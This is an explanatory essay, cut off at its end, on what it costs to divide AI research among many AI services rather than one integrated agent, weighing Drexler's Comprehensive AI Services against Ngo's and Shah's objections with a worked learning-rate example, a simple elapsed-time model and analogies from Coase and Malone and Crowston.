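# AI capability and the cost of coordinating research divided among AI services

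## What does it cost to divide research among AI services?

Coordination cost is the time, computation and errors that arise only because several workers divide a job. Software managers have written about it since the 1970s, when the workers were people. It now applies to AI as well, because AI systems can do much of the work of a research project. Whoever sets up such a project has to choose between a single system that does everything and many systems that each do a part.

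In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI research to come from many bounded services and sees no need for one general agent. Critics answer that the cost of coordinating the services would cancel the benefit. The usual reply is that AI can also do the coordinating, by writing interfaces, translating between components and combining their results, so the cost falls as AI improves. Whether that reply works depends on what the cost consists of and which cost has to fall.

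### Services and integrated agents

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise papers or write code. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. Anything outside the window has no effect on the model's output.

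An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a search or a program, reads the result and picks its next step. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers set the order of the steps in code.

A service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and returns a result. This definition depends more on the bounds than on how the system works internally. In a 2018 talk, Drexler described systems that do what someone wants in bounded time and with bounded resources, and he counted many agents among them. An integrated agent, by contrast, carries out a whole project and keeps track of the goal, the history and the intermediate results itself.

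Decomposition means dividing a project into parts for separate services or agents. In the simplest version, the services form a chain, and each works on the output of the one before it. A more flexible version has a coordinator, which divides the work, assigns it and combines the results. Engineers often call the coordinator an orchestrator and the agents it starts subagents. Components that pass work to each other need an interface, which is the agreed form and meaning of what they pass. Each transfer is called a handoff.

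### A learning-rate experiment

Suppose, for example, that someone has invented a new learning rate schedule and wants to know whether it improves a small language model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in many small steps to make its predictions less wrong. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and a schedule is a rule that changes the learning rate during training. A common one, the cosine schedule, raises the rate during a short warm-up and then lowers it along a cosine curve to near zero. Testing the new schedule takes six stages.

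| Stage | What happens | What the next stages need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Find earlier tests of schedules | The strongest known rivals and their settings |
| Experiment design | Choose the model, the data, the rivals and the number of runs | A plan |
| Code | Write the training program with each schedule in it | A program that follows the plan |
| Training run | Train one copy of the model, or several, per schedule | Logs of the loss, the measure of prediction error |
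| Analysis | Compare the losses and judge whether the gap could be chance | A result and its uncertainty |
| Write-up | Explain the method and the result to readers | A paper |

One agent can already do a good part of this work. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. But Karpathy had kept the job narrow by letting the agent edit only one file and giving it one number to lower.

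A single agent slows down as a job gets longer, because the model has to process its whole history again at every turn. In the tests of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a single agent took an average of 21.8 seconds per query, while a team built on the same small model took 7.9 seconds because each member read only a short prompt. Errors can also become more likely. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) describe an agent reconciling a ledger, with each transaction adding 400 tokens to its context. With their illustrative values, the chance of a mistake in one step rises from about 1% at the start to 5% by the twenty-second transaction and 19% by the hundredth. A fresh agent would start again near 1%, but with only a 300-token summary of the earlier work. When they ran a ledger task on one real model, the divided system was more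 accurate at all three lengths tested: 20, 50 and 100 steps. Dividing the work can therefore help, but the coordination cost has to be subtracted from the gain.

### The costs, in the order in which they arise

Someone, or some component, first has to decide where one part ends and the next begins. In the schedule project, it is not obvious whether the service that writes the code should also run the training. A service that does both can fix a crash immediately, whereas dividing the work means sending a message back after every crash. These choices are hard in research because findings change the plan. The literature search may show that the new schedule is an old one under another name, which would make the other five stages pointless. Coordinators can also divide work into too many parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early versions started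 50 subagents for simple queries.

Each part then needs a specification. The Anthropic engineers found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. When the brief was just "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. "Compare the new schedule with the standard one" is a similarly vague brief, because a fair comparison must hold many other things equal. In *SOLAR* (2026), a real test of a new schedule, the rival schedules share the codebase, data, model, batch size (how much text the model processes per step), sequence length and optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into adjustments). An integrated agent settles these points once and has them in its history, but in a chain someone must write them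 into the briefs for the code, the training run and the analysis.

Specifications never cover everything, so services also have to pass on context. If each service passes on everything it has, the next one must read it all again. In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, Zettl and Gosmar (2026) measured this added reading on 135 short programming tasks. They compared a single call to Claude Opus 5.5 with a pipeline in which the same model served in turn as planner, coder and reviewer. The pipeline used 4.9 times as many input tokens as the single call and about three times as many output tokens. A summary takes fewer tokens to read but leaves things out. For example, the design service may have chosen an unusually long warm-up because earlier runs had been unstable without it. If the summary gives the length but not the reason, a later service may "correct" it to the usual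 value.

Dividing research among services adds delays beyond those an integrated agent would face. Even an integrated agent has to wait for a training run to finish before analysing it. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a classic on managing software projects, compares such tasks to bearing a child, which takes nine months however many women the manager assigns. Division adds further waiting when one service depends on another. Anthropic's engineers wrote in 2025 that their lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect them in the meantime, so one slow search could block the whole system. In the schedule project, the training runs can go in parallel, but a question from the analysis service about an odd log entry has to wait until the training service can take it up.

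The work that is easiest to overlook is checking that the parts fit together. Suppose the code service sets the cosine schedule to last 100,000 steps, and the training service, told to save money, stops all the runs at 80,000. The program does not crash, but the cosine schedule never reaches its low final learning rates. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), a cosine schedule gives its best results only when its length matches the length of training, so the new schedule being compared with it may look better than it is. Real differences between schedules are small enough for this to decide the outcome. In *IMU-1* (2026), a study of training small language models, four variants of another schedule ended with a training loss between 0 and 3.5% above that of the cosine schedule. To catch the mismatch, someone has to compare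 the plan, the code and the logs, and this work exists only because three services made them. Human teams also spend a lot of time checking that parts fit. Brooks's rule of thumb for a software project sets aside a sixth of the schedule for coding and a quarter for testing the system once all the components are in hand.

Once someone finds the mismatch, work has to restart from the point where the mismatch arose. For the schedule project, that means new training runs, which are likely to be the most expensive stage, followed by a new analysis and write-up. Sometimes the division itself was wrong. Brooks warned that when managers add people to a late project, they have to divide the work again, and some finished work is lost. An integrated agent also makes mistakes and repeats work, so only the repetition caused by dividing work among services counts as coordination cost.

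Put together, these costs give the overhead share: coordination cost as a fraction of the total cost of the project.

### How the channels multiply

How quickly coordination work grows with the number of services depends on which ones have to communicate with each other. Brooks calculated that if each of *n* parts of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, or three for three parts, six for four, and 45 for ten. There are only ten channels if ten services each communicate with a single coordinator and not with each other.

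A chain of six stages needs only five handoffs, but some stages need more than the output of the stage before them. The analysis service needs the plan from the design stage as well as the logs from the training run, and the write-up needs something from all five earlier stages. Services must therefore either pass along material they don't use themselves or open extra channels outside the chain.

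Measurements on groups of AI agents are consistent with the worry about group size, though they do not test Brooks's formula. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20, which raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190, and kept the number of rounds the same. Most models completed more tasks in total, but a measure the paper calls pipeline efficiency dropped for nearly all of them, from 99.8% to 73.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% with o3-mini.

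A coordinator reduces the number of channels between services but not the amount of information that has to pass through them. A detail that one service could have sent straight to another now has to go through the coordinator. The coordinator also has to keep track of the goal, the plan, every result and the settings that later services depend on, and notice when two results conflict. All of this takes up room in its context window. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to an outside memory at the start, because the system cuts off the context beyond 200,000 tokens. A coordinator that keeps only summaries uses less context, but it may well overlook that the schedule was 100,000 steps long and the run 80,000. If it keeps the goal, the history and all the intermediate results, it differs from an integrated agent mainly in that other services do the work.

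### What has to fall

People who say AI will lower the cost of coordination may mean that each handoff will cost less, that overhead will be a smaller share of the total, or that AI services that divide the work will catch up with a single integrated agent. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another.

Coordination can take up a larger share of total time even as each handoff gets faster. In a hypothetical example, the six stages take 450 minutes of work and the five handoffs take ten minutes each, so coordination takes 50 of 500 minutes, an overhead share of 10%. If a better model halves the handoff time to five minutes and cuts the work to 100 minutes, the overhead share doubles to 20%, or 25 of 125 minutes. If handoffs then fall to one minute each and the work stays the same, the share drops below 5%. An integrated agent that does the same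 work in 100 minutes would still finish sooner than the services, unless dividing the work saves time elsewhere.

The experiment by Zettl and Gosmar shows such a gap in real systems. The software that passes messages between agents added only 7.2 milliseconds per handoff, or 0.11% of the pipeline's running time. Yet the pipeline cost 3.22 times as much as the single call, took 3.24 times as long and solved no more tasks. When they gave the planning and reviewing to a much cheaper model, the cost fell to 1.27 times that of the single call, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell to 8.1 percentage points below the single call's. Some of the extra money paid for planning and review that the single call did without, so not all of it is coordination cost in the strict sense. The tasks were also short and self-contained, which leaves a planner or reviewer little to add. The results might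 differ for a research project that runs for days.

Errors follow a similar pattern. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a whole problem, then gave two copies of it a part each and let them talk. The gap between the two scores, which they call the collaboration tax, shrank as capability rose across eleven models. This supports the claim that handoffs get better, but the weakest models lost about half of their solo success and the strongest still lost some.

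The reply to Drexler's critics depends on the claim that divided services catch up with an integrated agent. The critics compare two ways of doing the same project, and a developer who has an integrated agent gains nothing from cheap handoffs if the services still deliver a worse result for the same money. Testing the claim requires giving the single agent and the team the same amount of computation, since otherwise the team can win simply by using more. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2025 that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on their internal research evaluation. In their data, agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, and the engineers attribute the success of multi-agent systems mainly to using enough tokens.

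## What did Drexler claim, and what did his critics answer?

Drexler claims that AI services can match a single general agent with no loss of efficiency. In the sections of his 2019 report on integration, he argues from software practice, human organisations and the machine learning of the time. He doesn't compare costs there, so the claim depends only on these arguments.

Drexler argues against a more extreme system than an integrated agent that runs the learning-rate experiment. He calls it the artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single opaque system that can do everything, modifies itself and is apt to pursue goals in the outside world. An agent that runs one research project only has to keep track of that project. Even if nobody needs a self-modifying AGI agent, an integrated agent may still be the more efficient way to test a schedule. Drexler writes that what matters is the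 scope, quality and reliability of AI services and the time, cost and human effort it takes to acquire them. Coordination cost counts under that standard.

### Integration in the 2019 report

Drexler treats coordination as one more service. A full set of services would include one that coordinates the others and gives users a "seamless interface" to them, so the whole system would act much as people expect a well-behaved AGI agent to act. He says the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services means the same as the "general" in AGI. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide something beyond the services has misunderstood the model or must reject it as unfeasible or incoherent. The services cover every task by definition, because services that can build new services can fill any gap. The definition doesn't establish how much the coordinating service would cost to run, and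 Drexler warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

Drexler argues that a single agent also has to coordinate its abilities. An agent that designs an experiment, writes the code and analyses the results must somehow connect those abilities. He writes that such an agent must contain the functional equivalent of a full range of services and of the means to coordinate them, and concludes that the service model sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality.

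Drexler's argument supports the generality of AI services better than their efficiency. Services could use more resources to do the same job as an integrated agent, which doesn't have to write briefs for itself. Drexler's summary has efficiency in its heading and calls the service architecture "efficient" in its last sentence, but the text in between is about complexity and keeping AI in line with human goals.

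Drexler also answers critics who feared that his model would be expensive because someone would have to develop all those task-focused systems. Development costs arise when someone builds or improves a service, whereas coordination costs recur each time services work together, but his answer bears on both. In his view, people who start from an imagined all-purpose system see the problem as dividing it into parts, while real developers start with parts and join them, so they don't have to pay to divide a whole. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would combine separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and the interpretation of speech.

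That was a fair description of AI in 2019, but a laboratory in 2026 may well have an agent that can do most of the schedule project by itself. If it does, dividing the project means splitting up work that one system could do.

Drexler supports division by pointing to specialisation. An organic chemist's knowledge overlaps little with a financial manager's or a mechanical engineer's, so people can learn these trades in parallel and practise them with little contact. A coordinator of the specialists in a chemical plant needs only a limited part of their knowledge. Drexler argues that building all of that knowledge into one opaque system would reproduce the same division inside the system and hide it.

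How far this carries over to a research project depends on how loosely the project's parts connect. Chemistry and finance may need few links between them, but the later stages of the schedule project draw on several earlier ones. Specialisation among fields is therefore better evidence for dividing the work of a whole economy than for dividing one experiment.

Drexler's machine learning example has a similar limit. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The networks all had the same design but specialised during training, and the method allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. So division of labour can help even within a task that looks indivisible. But these networks learned their roles together, as parts of one model, so a defender of integrated systems could cite them just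 as well.

A broad system made of narrow ones needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space and services as tiles that cover regions of it, with broader services as larger tiles. Developers can match tasks to services in advance, or the system can do so while it runs, perhaps by comparing numerical representations of both. If no service covers a task, a service that develops other services can fill the gap, though the first use then takes extra time, data and computation. Drexler concludes that this makes it less urgent to broaden any single model. Good matching would make work easier to assign, but it does little to reduce the effort of later steps, such as handing over context or checking that the parts fit together.

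### The reply in four steps

The reply to the critics, that AI will do the coordinating, combines some of Drexler's claims with others that he does not make. Written out as an argument, it has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Coordination consists of tasks, such as dividing the work, finding a service for each part, writing interfaces, passing on context and checking that the results fit together.
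2. AI comes to automate all the tasks of research and development, including the tasks of coordination.
3. So coordination gets cheaper as AI improves.
4. So an integrated agent keeps no advantage over services.

Drexler comes close to stating the first step when he counts coordination as a service, though the list of tasks is not his. The second step is his central claim. He holds that the tasks that can be automated include those that make up AI research itself, and he expects developers to integrate diverse capabilities by "increasingly automated means".

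The third step is an addition to Drexler's argument. He comes nearest to it in a survey of ways to combine neural networks with conventional software, where he suggests that AI could help write glue code, the small programs that connect components. This would make existing functions easier to integrate, but he doesn't estimate the saving. The step is plausible for glue code, which programmers would otherwise write by hand. It doesn't follow for every coordination task, because automated work also uses computation. In Zettl and Gosmar's test, AI did all the planning and reviewing, and the pipeline still cost far more than a single call.

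The inference from the third step to the fourth is the weakest part of the argument. Coordination costs can fall a long way without reaching zero, and the same improvement that makes services better at handing over work makes an integrated agent better at doing that work. Drexler holds something like the fourth step, but he bases it on the hidden mechanism inside a single agent, not on falling costs.

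The reply therefore needs another premise. It could be that dividing the work brings gains, through specialisation or parallel work, that exceed the remaining cost of coordination. Or it could be that an integrated agent has the same coordination cost internally, where nobody sees it. Drexler gives reasons for both in 2019 but doesn't measure either.

### Objections from Ngo and Shah

Ngo (2019), an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, accepts much of it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single AI that can do nearly everything better than humans. He has doubts about what happens after that. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but "the less powerful each service is, the harder it is to combine them" into something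 that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's main example is writing the comments themselves. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading. The impression kept changing as he wrote, and it drew on much of what he knew about other things. He could not see how a set of services would divide the task of understanding an idea, or how a service that only did the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

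This is an objection to the first step because it suggests that some coordination is not a separate task that anyone could hand over. Suppose the training logs in the schedule project show an odd bump in the loss that matches a passing remark in a paper from the literature search. An integrated agent that still has the paper in its context may make the connection. A literature service would probably have left the remark out of its summary, since nobody knew then that it would matter. The analysis service can request the missing detail only if it has some sign that there is one.

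Ngo accepts that AI could consist of modules, but he objects to requiring people to specify, or at least understand, what each module does and what it passes to the others. He thinks this would make the system very uncompetitive, because people aren't clever enough to know which internal structures work best. He points out that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on the fairly simple tasks of 2019. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system at once on the final result instead of building and training its stages separately. Services could avoid the objection by learning their own interfaces, but Ngo holds that Drexler's model depends on each service performing a specific, known task. Otherwise, he writes, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

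Ngo also expects different services to need many of the same abilities, just as people use the same faculties for most of what they do. Merging the services would then be more efficient, especially if the merged system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. And if some service has to combine all the others for new tasks, it needs a broad understanding of the world. Ngo guesses that Drexler would describe this coordinator as a set of bounded services too. In that case, he says, the disagreement is about whether the divided coordinator can compete, which is the original question applied to the coordinator.

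Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objects to the fourth step. He agrees with Drexler that systems of services will come first, because structured approaches work earlier and with less computation. But he expects well-integrated systems to replace them gradually. He argues that with enough data, computation and model capacity, an opaque integrated system will do better at any particular task than a transparent collection of services. He grants that the collection of services will cope better with situations unlike those in its training.

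The best evidence Shah offers is the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, developers got large gains by replacing pipelines of separately designed stages with end-to-end training, and robotics seemed to be moving in the same direction. He also mentions academics who carry ideas from one field into another, and notes that people's intuitive understanding of each other is far better than psychology's explicit theories. Shah suspects that humans divide large projects into parts because their brains are limited.

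The pattern in vision and language is real, but it comes from tasks with plenty of training data and a clear measure of success, and research projects provide much less of either. End-to-end training is also different from letting one agent run a project, since an agent built on a language model can keep the whole project in its context even if nobody trained it on complete projects. The history of computer vision is therefore weak evidence about whether that agent would beat several copies of the same model that divide the work.

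Drexler answered Shah in correspondence. He believes that AGI agents seem more integrated, flexible and efficient than services only because people don't see the mechanism inside them. Whatever connects abilities within one agent could presumably connect services as well. For example, services could pass each other numerical representations instead of text, and developers could jointly train services that often work on the same task. This would meet Ngo's point about learned interfaces. But Shah replied that the more closely developers integrate the services, the more opaque the whole system becomes, and that the safety benefits Drexler expects depend on clear boundaries between services.

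On end-to-end training, Drexler referred Shah to an argument in the 2019 report that such training needs a goal, and a general system has many. Drexler asks what inputs and what objective would let one system learn conversation, driving and AI research efficiently, and he doubts that learning such different things together has any great advantage. He also argues that a component learns a subject better when it learns it in depth and for many uses. A model that only ever sees roads may not be ready for a child who runs after a ball, which happens rarely on roads and often on playgrounds. The argument is strong against training one undivided system for everything from scratch, but weaker against a general model that developers train broadly first and then adapt.

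Drexler and Shah also disagreed about why fields have so few connections. Drexler thinks fields such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek have few direct links because of the nature of the tasks, regardless of the limits of human minds. Shah attributes this to those limits, though he admitted he didn't know how to argue the point further. If Drexler is right, even a much more capable AI would lose little by keeping such fields apart, but if Shah is right, a capable enough AI would find useful connections that no human specialist has noticed, and separate services would miss some of them.

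About two years later, Shah gave a version of his view that leaves more room for services. He wrote that integrated systems outperform structured ones above some level of data, computation and capacity, and that this level is higher for harder tasks. At any given time, structured systems would do the most complex tasks. Integrated systems would later take these over, while people found still harder tasks for structured systems. He expected this pattern to hold until AI reached about human level or a little beyond. Research is among the most complex kinds of work, so on this view services might keep a share of it for a long time, even as integrated systems take over one stage after another. For example, integrated systems might take over literature search first and the planning of a long programme of experiments much later.

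### After large language models

In 2023, Drexler compared his report with the language models that had appeared since. He concluded that his general model of how people develop and organise AI fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems that each provide a specialised service, but one language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code.

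In 2019, Drexler had argued that putting every ability into a single agent would add complexity for no clear benefit. He later granted that language models show how one system can hold a broad range of abilities, and that this weakens his argument considerably, though not decisively. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. But he still saw no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent is worth more than a system of task-focused agents with the same abilities.

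He kept the claim that broad systems coordinate narrower ones. Developers were already combining language models with tools and other models, and adapting general models to particular jobs through further training or instructions. He noted that adapted models can perform better, cost less and behave more reliably. He moved away from the picture of tiles in a space, which he now described as a rather flat organisation, towards more stable patterns of delegation. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, until they became the functional equivalent of well-behaved general agents. He did not revisit the part of the report about writing glue code automatically.

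Language models weaken one of the old objections to Drexler's proposal, because development costs matter less if one model can act as literature searcher, programmer and reviewer after a change of instructions. But they also weaken his main reason in 2019 for dividing work, which was that specialists know different things. When the same model fills every role, the roles share the same knowledge, so the benefits of division have to come from shorter contexts, parallel work or adapted models. Language models also support part of Ngo's point about shared abilities, but that part concerns the model, not how the work is organised. A laboratory can run every service on one model and still divide the project, so a shared model does not by itself favour an integrated agent.

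In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back on two years of articles, Drexler writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration has become central. He cites a 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly come from such compound systems. Another later essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by more and more specialised domains. In this view, even being a generalist is a specialised role. That restores some of the case for specialists, provided that developers give the services different knowledge.

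Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also credits Drexler in *Import AI 441* (Clark, 2026) with understanding before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services and not as one inscrutable agent. But Shah and Ngo had also expected services to come first. They disagreed with Drexler about whether integrated agents would later overtake services, and the spread of compound systems by 2026 cannot settle that question. Developers may choose compound systems because these systems use more computation, as Anthropic's engineers found with their own.

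Drexler now recommends an organisation that also includes work a single agent could skip. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, several models propose competing plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans with the help of AI advisers, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed resources, and others monitor the results. He compares this to how human institutions get spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understands everything. The extra proposals and checks use more computation, which Drexler accepts because he wants AI that people can steer. He also writes that this kind of organisation emerges when stakes and complexity make it valuable. This claim is narrower than his 2019 one, and it may well not cover a small test of a learning rate schedule.

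## When would cheaper coordination favour dividing the work?

Dividing the work becomes more favourable when the cost of coordination falls relative to the cost of the work itself. A simple formula for elapsed time illustrates the trade-off. Its numbers are invented, so it can show how the quantities depend on each other but not how large they are in a real laboratory.

### A model of elapsed time

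Suppose one agent would need *W* hours for a project. A share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, and *k* workers, which may be services or subagents, split the rest evenly. Each worker also adds *c* hours of coordination that cannot overlap with anything else, as when a coordinator briefs the workers one after another and later checks each result. The elapsed time is then

*T* = *sW* + (1 − *s*)*W*/*k* + *ck*

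An integrated agent has nobody to coordinate with, so it takes *W* hours.

Let *W* be 100 hours and *s* be 0.3. In the learning-rate project, the 30 sequential hours might go into designing the experiment and judging the final result, and the other 70 into reading papers and writing and debugging code. The 70 hours exclude computer time for training runs, because an integrated agent can also start several runs at once.

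If each worker adds two hours of coordination, adding another worker saves time only if it shortens the divisible part by more than two hours. The sixth worker cuts that part from 14 hours to 11.7, but a seventh would save only 1.7 hours more. The fastest team has six workers and finishes in about 54 hours: 30 of sequential work, 11.7 of parallel work and 12 of coordination. If *c* is half an hour, the fastest team has 12 workers and takes about 42 hours.

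Coordination per worker has fallen to a quarter, but total coordination has only halved, from 12 hours to six, because the team has doubled. In general, the best number of workers is close to the square root of (1 − *s*)*W*/*c*, so total coordination falls only in proportion to the square root of *c*. The elapsed time never drops below the 30 sequential hours, so even with free coordination and unlimited workers, the team would be at most 3.3 times as fast as a single agent. This limit is Amdahl's law in parallel computing.

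The result also depends on how the workers communicate. The term *ck* fits a team with a coordinator. If every pair of workers needs its own channel, as in Brooks's calculation, and each channel takes two hours, the fastest team has three workers and finishes in 59 hours. If each channel takes half an hour, the fastest team has five workers and finishes in 49 hours. Total coordination time falls only from six hours to five, because the larger team needs more channels.

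All these teams are faster than the integrated agent, but they use more computation. If each hour of coordination counts once, the six-worker team uses 112 hours of processing and the 12-worker team 106, compared with 100 for the integrated agent. The overhead share is about 11% for the six-worker team and 6% for the 12-worker team. In this model, dividing the work only saves time. A laboratory that wants the most from a fixed amount of computation, as in an equal-budget comparison, would have no reason to divide the project, however little computation coordination required.

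### When the work speeds up too

The analysis so far reduces only the coordination overhead. A better language model would also read papers and write code faster, which would reduce *W*. The table shows the results for different combinations of these two reductions, with 30% of the work always done in sequence.

| Case | Work, *W* (hours) | Coordination per worker, *c* (hours) | One agent (hours) | Best team | Team's time (hours) |
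|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 100 | 6 workers | 53.7 |
| Coordination 4 times faster | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 12 workers | 41.8 |
| Work and coordination both 10 times faster | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 6 workers | 5.4 |
| Work 10 times faster, coordination 4 times faster | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 workers | 6.8 |
| Work 10 times faster, coordination unchanged | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 workers | 10.5 |

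If work and coordination speed up equally, every term in the formula shrinks by the same factor. The best team still has six workers and takes 54% as long as the integrated agent, but it saves less than five hours instead of 46, so dividing the work may be less worthwhile. If AI only automates coordination along with the rest of research, as the reply to Drexler's critics expects, the relative speed of services and an integrated agent doesn't change.

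Some coordination may not speed up at all. A person may need two hours to review each worker's output, or each worker may have to wait a fixed time for access to something. *c* should include only the extra review that division requires, since someone would presumably read an integrated agent's final result too. If *c* stays at two hours while the work becomes ten times faster, an integrated agent needs 10 hours, two workers need 10.5, and three need more than 11.

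Two workers save half of the divisible work and add 2*c* hours of coordination, so they beat a single agent only if *c* is less than a quarter of the divisible work. Larger teams need an even smaller *c* to break even. At the starting point the threshold is 17.5 hours per worker, far above the two hours that coordination takes. When the work becomes ten times faster, the threshold falls to 1.75 hours, which is less than coordination takes, so a single agent finishes sooner.

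The fourth row of the table is probably the most awkward for the reply. Coordination has become four times faster, but the work has sped up even more, so dividing the project now saves about a third of the time, down from almost half. A study that measured only the time spent on handoffs would show progress, even though the case for services had become weaker.

Faster agents may lead laboratories to take on larger projects. If a project involves ten times as much work, *W* is back at 100 hours, and dividing the work is worthwhile again even with two hours of coordination per worker. The formula therefore favours division for large projects and integrated agents for small ones. Faster AI raises the project size at which division becomes worthwhile, unless coordination speeds up at the same rate.

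### Inventions that change two costs

Economists have made a similar comparison since Coase (1937) asked, in *The Nature of the Firm*, why firms exist if markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for each exchange. Inside a firm, someone directs the work instead. A firm tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm.

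Coase remarks in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market, so their effect on the size of firms depends on which cost they change more. For example, the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising. In the main text, he expects the telephone to make firms larger because it lowers the cost of organising people in different places.

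The same applies to language models. A better model writes clearer briefs, which makes it easier for services to contract with each other, but it also keeps track of longer projects, which makes it easier for one agent to do everything. We therefore can't tell from better briefs alone which arrangement has gained more. The analogy with firms is rough, because a firm contains many people and in some ways resembles a coordinator with its subagents, but this doesn't affect the comparison of how much easier each arrangement has become.

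Coase also notes that a buyer who needs a service over a long period often cannot say in advance exactly what he will want, so the contract only sets limits and he decides the details later. Coase expects firms to emerge where a very short contract would be unsatisfactory. Similarly, nobody can write a complete brief for analysing a training run before the logs exist, because nobody knows which oddities will need explaining. AI can make the brief almost effortless to write, but that does not supply the missing knowledge.

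Other parts of his account favour division. He expects organising to become more costly and error-prone as a firm takes on more transactions, especially dissimilar ones. This resembles Drexler's argument that chemistry and finance belong to separate specialists, and suggests that an integrated agent may do better within one experiment than across many fields.

Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, are more optimistic about structures that need a lot of coordination, which they define as managing dependencies between activities. They compare coordination with transport. When trains and cars made travel cheaper, people gave up horse-drawn carriages, travelled more, and eventually moved to distant suburbs that would have been impractical before. Similarly, they argue, if information technology makes coordination cheaper, it should replace some older forms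 of coordination, increase the total amount, and make room for organisations that used to be too expensive to coordinate.

The increase can cancel the saving. Malone and Crowston describe an organisation that used a computer conferencing system to help remove a layer of middle managers. Several years later it had created almost as many new positions at the same grade for staff specialists. They suggest that resources freed from simple communication may have gone into more complex analysis that nobody would have attempted before.

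The formula produces a milder version of this, since a fourfold fall in *c* doubles the team. Total coordination still falls because the amount of work is fixed. But a laboratory could respond to the lower *c* by doing more work. Suppose it expands the parallel part of the project from 70 hours to 280, perhaps by testing many more rival schedules, while the sequential part stays at 30 hours. With *c* at half an hour, 24 workers would finish in 53.7 hours and spend 12 hours on coordination, the same as the original team of six. A single agent would need 310 hours, so division would be much more attractive than before even though coordination takes just as long.

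Malone and Crowston also review an argument similar to the reply to Drexler's critics. Buying something on a market often takes more coordination than producing it within a firm, so a general fall in the unit cost of coordination should save more on markets, making them more attractive and firms smaller. The formula gives the same result as long as *W* stays the same, since *c* applies only to the team. Holding *W* fixed is reasonable for an airline reservation system, which helps travel agents sell tickets but doesn't help anyone fly the plane. It is much less reasonable for a language model, which does the research as well as the coordinating.

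### Handoffs that have to succeed together

Handoffs can also spoil the result. Suppose each handoff passes on what the next service needs 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the project. With 20 handoffs, the chance that all succeed is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. A better model then halves the failure rate to 0.5%, but because coordination is now cheaper, the laboratory also divides the project more finely and has 40 handoffs. The chance that all succeed is still about 82%, because the expected number of failures is 0.2 in both cases.

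If the laboratory notices each ruined project at the end and starts again, it needs 1.22 attempts on average. This raises the average time for the model's 12-worker team from 42 hours to 51. The team is still quicker than an integrated agent that takes 100 hours and makes no serious mistakes, but it uses about 130 hours of processing instead of 106. For 95% of projects with 40 handoffs to succeed at the first attempt, each handoff would have to succeed about 99.87% of the time.

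If checks catch and repair nine out of ten failed handoffs, the chance that all 40 handoffs succeed rises from 82% to 98%. Suppose checking doubles the coordination time per worker from half an hour to one hour. The best team then has eight workers and takes about 47 hours, five hours longer than without checks. For most projects, the added reliability would be worth the extra time, especially if AI can do the checking.

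In some ways, this calculation is too harsh on dividing the work. Many failures are harmless, or the next service detects them and repeats the request. Failures also tend to cluster, as when one vague brief goes to five services. For the same average number of failures, clustering leaves more projects with none but some with several. An integrated agent's errors also compound, and in Anchan and Sen's model they become more likely at each step as its history grows, so a fair comparison includes the rising risk of both approaches.

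Multiplying the reliability of the handoffs also overestimates the chance of success, because some faults don't arise in any single handoff. For example, both services may report their own settings correctly even though the schedule is longer than the training run. Each handoff would count as a success, but the experiment would still be flawed.

### What a single decision-maker gains

Even with perfect handoffs, a team cannot do better than someone who knows everything the team knows and uses it well. This argument comes from the economic theory of teams, which goes back to Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). In this theory, a team is made up of people who want the same thing but have different information and control different decisions.

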